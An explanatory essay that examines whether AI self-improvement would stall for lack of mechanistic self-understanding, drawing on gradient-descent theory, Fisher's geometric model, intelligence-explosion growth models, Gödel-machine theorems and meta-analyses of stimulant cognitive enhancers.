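# Whether self-improvement stalls when a mind lacks mechanistic understanding of itself

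## The argument and the terms it uses

People have tried for decades to improve healthy brains with drugs, but the gains have been small. Most classes of psychiatric drug were discovered by accident, when doctors noticed an effect before anyone could explain how the drug acted. One reading of this history is that nobody understands how the brain's parts produce memory or judgement well enough to predict what a given change will do, so anyone trying to improve a brain has to rely on trial and error.

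An argument in AI forecasting applies this reading to machines. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system making itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements. If this happened fast, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, which is why forecasters care whether it is possible. But today's AI systems have no more insight into their own workings than people have into their own neurons. If this lack of insight is why drugs have done so little for healthy brains, an AI that tries to improve itself should get stuck too.

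### Weights, training and interpretability

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that stand for something, such as words or pixels, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces numbers that stand for an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and they determine what it does. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to enter them by hand.

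In outline, training a language model starts with weights set to random numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and a formula calculates the training error, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The training program then uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the weights would raise the error fastest. It moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with more text an enormous number of times.

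If a model has a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², then at w = 5 the error is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the error drops to 2.56. Training a real model applies the same kind of step to billions of weights at once.

So the gradient gives a developer information about which way to change the weights, but no explanation of why a step helps or what else in the model's behaviour will change as a result. A developer who follows it can end up with a model that writes excellent code and still not know which weights are responsible.

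Mechanistic understanding, which that developer lacks, means knowing how a system's parts produce its abilities, well enough to predict what a given change will do. Interpretability research tries to gain this understanding of neural networks by studying their weights and internal activity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible and that the models were "black boxes", but he thinks that has changed. Understanding can also be partial, so a researcher may know how one small ability works and nothing about the rest.

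### Three premises and a conclusion

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Present AI lacks mechanistic understanding of its own weights.
2. A mind without that understanding can change itself only by blind search: trying changes without knowing which will help, and keeping those that score better.
3. Blind search on a complex mind gives small gains that do not compound.

Therefore self-improvement stalls until interpretability improves.

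The argument depends on what "blind search" means. Many methods fall between full mechanistic understanding and random tinkering, such as following a gradient, or experimenting with a rough theory and good records of the last hundred experiments. If "blind search" covers everything short of mechanistic understanding, the second premise is true by definition, but the third becomes a very strong claim, because it applies to gradients and well-run experiments as much as to guesswork. If the phrase means something close to random tinkering, the third premise is easier to believe, but the second looks false, since an AI plainly has other options. To support the conclusion, both premises must hold under the same meaning.

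The third premise also bundles two claims, one about the size of gains and one about whether they compound. Gains compound when they last and either make later gains easier to find or at least add to them. Small gains that compound can become large, since improving by 1% a round, with each gain building on the last, comes to nearly a twentyfold improvement after 300 rounds. A large gain that doesn't compound leads to no further improvement. Most of the disagreement is therefore about compounding, and the size of any one step matters less.

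### What the system would be changing

"Change itself" is ambiguous too. An AI system could try to improve at least three things, which would require quite different amounts of understanding.

An AI system could change particular weights directly. This is the closest parallel to acting on a living brain, and it is where the first premise applies most strongly. No labels identify a block of weights as the memory system or as the part that does arithmetic, so a system that knew its memory was poor would still not know which of several billion numbers to change.

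A model trying to improve itself could work on the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the layers fit together), data, objective and learning algorithm that produce the weights. People wrote the recipe in ordinary programming languages and described much of it in papers. A model can read all of that even if it cannot interpret its own weights. It can also learn what happened when people changed the mix of data in the past, without knowing how any of the resulting networks works inside.

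Or it could improve the tools and code around it, such as the instructions it receives at the start of a task, the files where it keeps notes, or the program that runs several copies and compares their answers. This is ordinary software, and most of it is legible.

Two further terms distinguish what gets improved. Direct self-modification means that a system chooses and makes changes to its own weights or the code it runs on. AI research automation means that AI systems do the work of AI researchers, usually to build a successor rather than to edit themselves. The two differ in speed and cost. An edit to existing weights takes moments to make and perhaps minutes to test, while a new recipe for a leading model requires a training run that can cost many millions of dollars, although researchers try most ideas on small models first.

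The first premise is about weights, but the conclusion is about every kind of self-improvement. The conclusion follows only if ignorance of the weights also severely hampers work on the recipe and the surrounding code. That is not obvious, and the experience of human AI researchers counts against it, since they have kept producing better models without understanding how those models work internally. How far AI systems can take over that work is a separate empirical question.

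The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. A person has one brain and cannot try ten thousand variants of it overnight and keep the best, whereas an AI system can copy itself and experiment on the copies, so it can make far more attempts even if both are searching blindly.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He argued that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

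Good's monograph gives support to both sides of the question of whether this takes understanding. Near the start, he wrote that designing such a machine required a better understanding of how the brain works or how people think, and perhaps both. In the next paragraph, he expected an artificial neural network to work out much of the detail by learning from reward and correction, as a child does, while its builders found the right settings by "successive approximation", a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment. That is fairly close to how people build AI now. Good also guessed that if a machine with ordinary human intelligence were possible, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, and doubling the spending requires no new theory of the mind. The loop he described ran mainly through successor machines, so it is closer to AI research automation than to direct self-modification.

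Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, made self-understanding central to the argument. He used the term "seed AI" for a system built from the start to understand and modify itself, and so improve recursively. His December 2008 blog post "Recursive Self-Improvement" is a well-known statement of the idea. It was part of an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

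The post's central example is an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses the old algorithm itself, so if it succeeds, it can install the new one in its own code and so redesign the mind that solves problems. Yudkowsky called this "rewriting your own source code in RAM" and contrasted it with human inventions such as farming and science, which did not change the inventors' neural circuitry. He argued that people cannot do the equivalent because they cannot see their brain's algorithms through introspection. They cannot trace how the wiring of their hippocampus (a part of the brain that stores memories) affects how well they do their job, so they don't know what to change. His optimism about AI depended on AI being different in this respect. He expected that an AI that started as a tangle and made changes no better than random would gain much less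 from self-improvement and would probably stay inert.

That is nearly the same as the second and third premises, and it comes from someone famous for the opposite conclusion. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came in between and produced AI that was capable but tangled.

The same post also contains evidence against the third premise. Natural selection works without insight. Variants close to what already exists arise, and those that reproduce are kept. Yet Yudkowsky found no sign of diminishing returns between early brains and human ones. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took from *Homo habilis*. Nor did human intelligence need a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of human build, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as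 large. This history would be hard to explain if blind search on a complex mind always stopped finding improvements. But the process took hundreds of millions of years, so it gives only modest support for expecting rapid improvement. Natural selection also worked on genes, which resemble a training recipe more than weights, and never rewired an adult brain.

Hanson did use lack of understanding as a reason for doubt. In a 2010 post in the same collection, he compared a mind to New York City, which works very well although no one can explain at a deep level why. He argued that cities improve through many details and that minds likewise "best improve gradually", because nobody ever knows enough to manage a vast redesign of something so interdependent. He made a related point about Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools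 that would help his team build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at making tools. In Hanson's view, good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. These are reasons to doubt a sudden explosion but not to expect a stall, since cities and computer tools both kept improving.

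The science fiction writer Ted Chiang came closer to the drug comparison in his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Chiang asked what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise another person's to 350, and that person would work out how to reach 400. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has managed to raise anyone's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Chiang also doubted that more intelligence would bring self-understanding. Biologists, whose own brains have some 86 billion neurons each, have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still cannot completely explain its behaviour.

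Chiang considered the objection that one might raise a system's intelligence without fully understanding it. This would require what he called "intelligence knobs", hidden settings that a clever enough agent could find and turn, and he saw few good candidates. He examined one, hardware speed. An AI with the skill of an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, would do a century of work. He estimated that at a thousand lines of code a day, this would be almost enough to write Windows XP, but it would not guarantee the research breakthrough needed to create a smarter AI.

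The point about speed is fair, but the essay overlooks that AI developers in 2021 were already increasing the size of their networks and of the data the networks learn from. Good's remark about doubling the cost had anticipated something like this. Chiang also allowed that recursive improvement happens at the level of a whole civilisation, where people build on one another's inventions. He pointed to Arabic numerals and calculus, which made a great deal of further mathematics possible without improving anyone's brain. He granted that human-level AIs might do the same, though he thought it would take a prohibitively large number of them. These concessions imply that improvement can compound without a mind understanding its own machinery.

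The term's meaning has since drifted. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had published a piece on its own research that used the initials RSI without spelling them out. He also quoted a forecast that Claude, Anthropic's model, will discover "compute multipliers" by itself, meaning ways to get more out of the same computing power. The forecast describes the automation of AI research. Der Spiegel (2026) reported a stricter standard from a researcher named Yang, who said a genuinely self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would plan everything else. Yang said humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. This standard tests independence, so an AI could meet it without understanding anything about its own weights.

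The drift affects both the case for an explosion and the case for a stall. Yudkowsky's case for an explosion assumed a mind with a clear view of its own code, so it does not automatically apply to AI researchers working on a black box. The case for a stall does not automatically apply to them either. Someone can distinguish transparent self-rewriting from automated research, accept the first premise completely, and still reject the conclusion because they expect automated research to speed up AI development considerably.

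*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a forum post of May 2023, comes close to making the whole argument. It accepts that deep learning rules out a sudden takeoff for now, and says this will change once an AI can largely interpret its own internals. But ruling out a sudden takeoff is a weaker claim than predicting a stall. *What is recursive self-improvement?*, an explainer page, contrasts brain surgery and nootropics (substances people take to think better) with self-editing by AI, on the grounds that AI systems are programs and programs can be edited. A footnote concedes that this probably does not extend to the weights of current models. The drug version of the argument seems not to have been published, and is best read as a reconstruction from these parts.

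### What would count as a stall

A stall means that successive gains shrink so fast that their total stays small, however long the process runs. This is stricter than "progress slows down", because shrinking gains can still add up to a large total.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points on some scale and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The total never passes 20 points. If each round gains nine-tenths as much as the last, the limit is 100 points. In general, with a first gain g and a ratio r below 1, the total approaches g / (1 − r). Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one more on average and grows if it leads to more than one. A process that dies out can still go a long way first. At a ratio of 0.9994, the same formula gives a total of about 1,670 neutrons for each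 starting neutron.

Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. This happens if the second round gains half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter, and so on, though the total then takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times the first gain. Such slow progress is not a stall in the strict sense, but the difference may not matter to a forecaster who cares about the next five years.

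The meaning of "small" depends on the scale. In human trials, researchers often use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between treated and untreated groups measured in standard deviations. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an SMD of 0.2 corresponds to 3 points, and Chiang's jump from 70 to 100 would be an SMD of 2. AI has no equally settled unit. Scores on a fixed test are a poor substitute, because a model that already answers 98% of the questions correctly has almost no room to score higher, so its scores may level off even if the model is still improving.

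There are clear historical cases of self-improvement stalling. Chiang and Yudkowsky both use the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine code. Run on its own source code, it produces a faster version of itself, but a second run produces the same thing. Yudkowsky adds EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's early AI program, which rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, got noticeably better, made a few more changes and then stalled. Neither case fits the argument neatly, however. A compiler has full access to its own source code, all of which is readable. It stops improving because it has a fixed set of optimisations and has already applied them, so a stall alone does not show that opacity was the cause.

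A useful test would let an AI system work on itself, or on a line of successors, for many rounds, with a constant computing budget and no new ideas from people. Without those controls, human ingenuity or extra hardware could hide a stall. The system would have stalled if its gains fell towards zero within a few rounds and longer searches did not revive them. To test whether missing understanding was the cause, the experimenters would then give one group of stalled systems better interpretability tools and another group extra computing power of equal value. If the argument is right, only the first group would start improving again.

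The result would also have to apply to the right kind of self-improvement. If edits to weights produced no gains while changes to the training recipe kept producing them round after round, direct self-modification would have stalled, but self-improvement in the wider sense would have continued.

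## What theory says about improving a system without understanding it

The best formal case for the claim that blind search gives only small gains comes from evolutionary biology. In a 1930 book, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. One point in that space is the best combination of traits, and fitness depends only on the organism's distance d from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. Fisher asked how often such a move brings it closer to the optimum. For large n, the formula that Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give for the chance amounts to

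1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

The formula follows from two effects of a random mutation. A mutation of length r is spread over all n traits, so the part that points towards or away from the optimum is typically only about r/√n. Almost all of the movement is sideways, which adds about r²/2d to the distance d from the optimum. The mutation helps only if it also moves the system towards the optimum by more than that amount.

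With d = 1 and r = 0.1, the sideways loss is 0.005. At 100 traits, the forward part has a typical size of 0.01, so a mutation helps if its forward part is more than half that size and in the right direction, which happens about 31% of the time. At 10,000 traits, the typical size is 0.001, so the forward part must be more than five times that, and the chance drops to about 3 in 10 million. A hundredfold increase in traits therefore makes success about a million times rarer. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) reports that, with many traits, even helpful mutations point almost at right angles to the optimum, because each also slightly shifts a great many other traits.

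The search doesn't have to stall in this model, though, because someone whose changes keep failing can make smaller ones. At 10,000 traits, cutting r from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the chance of success back to 31%, though each success then gains less. With the best compromise between chance of success and size of gain, a searcher who keeps only helpful changes and shrinks the step in proportion to the remaining distance halves that distance about every 3.4n tries. That is 340 tries for 100 traits and 34,000 for 10,000 traits. A pharmacologist cannot run 34,000 clinical trials, but a program that scored a thousand variants a second would need about half a minute. Fisher's model therefore supports what the third premise says about the size of each gain, but not what it says about compounding, since the search keeps its gains and adds to them until it reaches the optimum.

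Improvement does stall when the list of possible changes is finite. Hwang and colleagues studied a version of the model with L available mutations, each of which the organism either has or lacks. Suppose there is one trait, the optimum is 1 unit away, and the two available mutations move the organism 0.8 and 1.0 units towards it. An organism that acquires the 0.8 mutation first ends up 0.2 units short. Adding the other mutation would overshoot by 0.8, and losing the first would return the organism to its starting point, so no single change helps, although swapping one mutation for the other would reach the optimum exactly. Hwang and colleagues found that the number of peaks, points where no single change helps, grows exponentially with L. The optimising compiler stops improving for a related reason.

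### What the gradient adds

Training a neural network differs from Fisher's process because the training program calculates which direction reduces the error before it changes the weights. The size of this advantage follows from similar geometry. If every method takes steps of the same length, short enough that the error changes linearly along them, a step directly against the gradient reduces the error the most. With that reduction counted as 1, a random step among n weights typically changes the error by about 1/√n. Half of all random steps increase the error, and if the searcher rejects those steps, the average gain per try is 1/√(2πn).

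The gradient step therefore gains about √(2πn) times as much, or roughly 250,000 times as much for a network with 10 billion weights. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015), which compares seven ways of training a network, derives the same dependence on √n. It also shows that taking the best of many random directions from the same starting point helps little, because the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tries. Under the bell-curve approximation, the best of a million random steps gains only about twelve times as much as one.

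The gradient also takes little computation to find. A programmer could nudge each weight in turn and measure how the error changes, but this takes one run of the network per weight, or 10 billion runs. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the error through the layers and finds the slope for every weight with roughly as much computation as one extra run.

All this counts heavily against the second premise, that a mind without mechanistic understanding can change itself only by blind search. Backpropagation can be used without knowing what any weight is for. An AI with access to its weights and to ordinary training code could use it to train a copy of itself while knowing nothing about how its own memory or reasoning works.

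Backpropagation does depend on knowledge, as a defender of the argument could point out. The training program has the exact value of every weight and a record of every multiplication that uses it, and the gradient predicts how a small change to any weight will affect the error. This weakens the comparison with drugs, because nobody can read the strength of every synapse in a living brain and calculate how much each contributed to a mistake. But knowledge of the arithmetic only predicts a single number. It doesn't explain how the parts produce an ability such as translation or planning, which is the understanding that present AI lacks. Interpretability researchers study this question, but it remains mostly unanswered for neural networks. For the brain, both kinds of knowledge are missing, so the modest record of cognitive drugs cannot show which gap is responsible.

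### How many dimensions matter

Comparing the two methods at the same step length understates the disadvantage of random search. Fisher's result implies that random steps must also be shorter, by a factor of about √n, or sideways drift will cancel the progress. The two factors of √n together make random search slower by a factor of about n. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) reaches the same figure by a different argument, finding that without further assumptions, training from random perturbations is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of weights. The penalty also appears in practice. In the simulations of *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025), the time needed to estimate a gradient from perturbations grew with the number of weights. A small digit-recognition network in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy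 with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) reached 92.3% accuracy by random perturbation and 97.7% by gradient descent.

Blind search on a large model would be hopeless if every dimension mattered, because the penalty would then be 10 billion. In practice, far fewer dimensions may matter, which would make the penalty smaller.

Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, estimated how harmful or helpful mutations are across the genomes of mice, fruit flies and yeast. They found that Fisher's predictions fitted more consistently when complexity was considered gene by gene than when whole species were ranked by it. Earlier work that they cite found that most mutations affect only a few traits. Such a mutation is a move in a space of a few dimensions, even if the organism has thousands of traits.

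In a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the effective rank, which is the total curvature of the error surface divided by the curvature in the steepest-curving direction. Sideways drift does harm only in directions where the surface curves upwards, and the effective rank is roughly a count of those directions. Suppose gradient descent needs about T steps to reach a point where the surface is nearly flat, and the effective rank is at most about E. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* that a random search that keeps only improving steps then needs about E × T evaluations, up to a constant factor. They also proved that no randomised method can do better by more than a constant factor, as long as E × T is no larger than the number of weights. With a billion weights and E = 200, random search therefore needs hundreds or low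 thousands of times as many evaluations as gradient descent needs steps, not a billion times as many.

Peng and colleagues showed that searching on a fixed schedule instead of at random can lose most of the reduction in evaluations, because in the worst case it takes about one evaluation per weight to find each useful direction. A random direction nearly always has some component along the directions that matter, whereas a fixed schedule may test all the others first. In the example above, with T = 1,000, a systematic search could need on the order of a million times as many evaluations as a random one.

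Low effective rank, however, is an assumption about real models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* does not measure it for a large language model, because that would take too much computation. The paper relies instead on studies of other deep networks and on evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, can take place within fewer than 200 dimensions. It also assumes that earlier training has left the model in a favourable position. The assumption seems reasonable for fine-tuning, since the method worked on models with up to 66 billion weights. Random search can therefore be a practical way to adjust a capable model, but the theory gives no reason to think that it could have built the model from random weights.

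### The need for a trustworthy score

A gradient describes only the slope at the current weights. In the earlier one-weight example, a step size of 1.5 instead of 0.1 moves the weight past the best value, 3, to −1 and raises the error from 4 to 16. The slope also doesn't show whether a better design lies beyond a region of worse ones. Someone who understood why a network makes its mistakes might go straight to that better design, and mechanistic understanding would probably be most useful here.

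Gradient descent also needs a number to reduce, such as the error in predicting the next word. Nobody has written down a formula for good research, so an AI trying to improve at research would have to use a substitute, such as whether its code passes tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-improvement is stronger where the signal that scores it is better. Formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs, rank highest, and a model's unaided judgement of its own work ranks lowest. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades elsewhere. The survey's conclusion is an interpretation rather than a measured correlation, and the literature is very young, with 74% of the papers appearing in 2026. It still fits the theory well, because gradient descent and random search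 both depend entirely on telling better results from worse ones.

Understanding might partly make up for a poor way of scoring changes. An engineer who knows how a bridge carries its load can predict the effect of a thicker beam without building it. But even an AI that could predict every consequence of an edit would need a standard for judging which consequences are better.

Having a score isn't enough either, because improving it on limited evidence can be self-defeating. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that changes itself only when it has a formal proof that the change will immediately raise its utility, its own measure of how well it is doing. In one example, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its utility. With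 20 different numbers as training data, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect result on those 20 examples is no evidence that the agent will classify the next one correctly.

Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Normally, a learner with enough data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the full set of rules it could reach by modifying itself has bounded capacity. One measure of capacity is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. To preserve the guarantee, they propose a "Two-Gate" rule, which accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

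The agent in this theorem knows exactly what each edit will do to its utility and can still ruin its ability to learn, so the problem is too little evidence, not opacity. But the theorem is narrow. It assumes independent examples from a fixed source and considers one kind of self-modification at a time. It also concerns only a worst-case guarantee, and a system can perform well without one. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise their training data yet still perform well on new cases.

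### Whether small gains add up

A search with a good direction and a sound score may still produce smaller and smaller gains. Fourteen successive gains of 5% nearly double performance, multiplying it by 1.98. If each gain is instead 80% of the one before, so that 5% is followed by 4% and then 3.2%, the total after fourteen rounds is 27%, and no number of further rounds would bring it to 28%. The first two gains are almost the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs some account of why later gains would or wouldn't shrink.

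Economists have a model for this. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in a paper for a research organisation, Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of hardware provides. Its speed of improvement is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. It allows for duplication and poor coordination, which mean that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does the research, L equals the available computing power C multiplied by A. Substituting this in gives

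dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With computing power held constant, growth accelerates if the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, and when λ is larger than β, the extra workers more than make up for the extra difficulty. If λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last when β = 0.5, and 23% more when β = 1.1.

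Efficiency still grows without limit when this condition fails. With β = 1.1, it grows roughly as time to the power 3.3. Lower exponents give slower growth, and low enough exponents make it too slow to matter. A strict stall, where efficiency levels off, requires something outside the equation, such as a ceiling on A. Ord considers several possible ceilings, including the best possible algorithm for a given kind of network and the limits of the training data.

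Understanding does not appear in the equation. If researchers who don't understand why their methods work have fewer good ideas, δ is lower, which slows everything by a constant factor but doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. Even a compounding slowdown would require the lack of understanding to raise β, so that these researchers run out of good ideas sooner than researchers who understand their systems. The third premise requires at least this claim, which is much more specific than saying that researchers don't understand what they are working on. Ord states the condition but doesn't measure either exponent. He also points out that A stands for efficiency, so the model describes an explosion of research labour and only indirectly one of intelligence.

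His main contribution concerns what he calls generation time, the time one system takes to improve the next. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, so when the exponent is above 1 it gives a singularity, meaning that efficiency passes every finite level before some fixed date. But real improvements arrive in steps. If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential but cannot produce a singularity.

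Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the times of successive rounds have a finite sum and that the gains add up to infinity. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into ten years, and even gains that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ would exceed any finite level before the ten years were up. If rounds can't get shorter than a month, the process reaches that floor after 24 rounds and about nine years. From then on it completes twelve rounds a year, and a fixed percentage gain per round gives ordinary exponential growth.

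The length of a round of self-improvement depends on what the AI is changing. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a new chipmaking technology, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for the code around a model. That code is the easiest thing for an AI to understand and change, but Ord expects that an agent that keeps redesigning it while the model stays fixed will make some improvements and then run out of new ones to find. If he is right, the fastest kind of self-improvement is also the most likely to stall, for a reason unrelated to whether the AI can read its weights. Ruling out a singularity also doesn't show that progress would stall. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

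### Whether a self-improver needs a description of itself

Some theorists have tried to use the mathematics of computation to show that self-improvement requires self-knowledge. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving system called the Gödel machine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the machine as running a problem-solving program alongside another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, initial state, environment and possible rewards. It rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now has a higher expected value than continuing to search for a better one. If the axioms are consistent and its goal can be stated formally, every change it makes is optimal for that goal.

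This guarantee applies only to the changes the machine makes, and the machine may not find any. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every possible modification whether it is an improvement. The Gödel machine avoids the problem by skipping any change it can't prove is an improvement. So an AI could have a complete formal account of its own code and hardware and still improve very slowly, because useful changes are hard to prove useful. Builders of practical systems have given up the proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges its changes by test results.

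Zhang and colleagues go further and propose an "introspection threshold". They conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself without outside help only if it contains a description of itself that it can read, simulate and modify. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equal or better ones. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it both followed and copied.

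They prove part of this. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain its own source code without anyone supplying it. Using this, they construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified successor. They prove that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. They also prove a converse. If a finite system can rewrite any part of itself, computes every change itself and isn't given its own code from outside, it must contain a description of its whole working body and some machinery for reading it.

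These theorems show which changes are possible, not which are improvements. In the proof that the program can become any other program, it counts through all possible strings of code until it reaches the target, accepting every change without checking whether it is an improvement. For a target only 1,000 bits long, this could take more than 10^300 steps. Zhang and colleagues state that the threshold is a conjecture, and they treat their claim that current language models fall below it as a judgement about architecture, which doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They point to self-improvement loops that level off after a few rounds, but they also discuss other causes, including unreliable feedback and the damage that models suffer when they train on their own output. They note that this damage would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

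Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system must have a description of itself, but their proof requires only that the system can produce a complete copy of its own code. They consider the edit that changes nothing, which the system carries out by outputting all of its code. A short program that prints its own text can do the same, and nobody would credit it with understanding. Zhang and colleagues go on to describe introspection as the ability to find and correct one's own deficiencies. That ability is much closer to mechanistic understanding, but their theorems don't show that a self-improver needs it.

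A copy is still very useful, because the system can edit it, run it and measure the result. Training already works much like this. The assumption that nobody supplies the code from outside is also unlikely to hold in practice, since a model's weights are stored in files and a company that wanted its AI to work on them could give it access. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system with that access needs no internal description, but they regard it as dependent on outside support. This dependence limits the system's autonomy but leaves open how far it could improve.

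## Trials of cognitive enhancers in healthy people

The comparison between AI and the brain starts from the claim that drugs do little for healthy minds. Experimenters have tested this claim many times, mostly with three prescription stimulants. Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil treats narcolepsy. Some students and workers without either condition take these drugs to try to think better.

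Pharmacologists know a good deal about what these drugs do to brain cells. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which carry signals between cells. Modafinil also acts on dopamine, but its effect is weaker and less well understood. Nobody knows exactly how any of the three would improve memory or attention.

### What a trial and a meta-analysis measure

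In a placebo-controlled trial, participants are randomly assigned to take either the drug or an identical capsule with no active ingredient. If the trial is double-blind, neither the participants nor the experimenters know who took which until the end. The difference between the two average scores then estimates the drug's effect, separate from those of practice and expectation. Many trials of enhancers use a crossover design, in which everyone takes both the drug and the placebo, on different days.

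A trial with 20 participants will often miss a small effect. A meta-analysis combines many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Trials may report results in different units, such as words or milliseconds, so the analyst first converts each result to a standardized mean difference (SMD), which is measured in standard deviations.

Suppose people on placebo remember 20 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and people on the drug remember 21. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference of 1 word divided by 5, or 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.12 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and 0.21 moves them to about the 58th. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium (the 69th percentile) and 0.8 large (the 79th).

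These percentiles apply only to the task in the trial, which is usually narrow. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues gave 48 healthy men a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. In one test, the men responded as fast as they could whenever a counter appeared on a screen. Caffeine cut their average response time from 403 to 390 milliseconds, which is a real improvement in sustained attention but not in intelligence. The men also took a test of logical reasoning with geometrical patterns, which is much closer to an IQ test, and none of the drugs significantly changed their scores. With 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. Even so, multiplying modafinil's SMD of 0.12 by 15 does not show that the drug adds two points of IQ.

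### The stimulants, drug by drug

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest comparison, pooling 47 studies of people who had slept normally. The table gives its SMDs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
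|---|---|---|---|
| All abilities together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response) | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating (replacing old items in memory with new ones) | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
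| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Methylphenidate has the best record. It would move an average person to about the 67th percentile in recall and the 66th in sustained attention. But the recall figure comes from only four studies, and the result for inhibitory control is no longer statistically significant if any one of four particular studies is left out.

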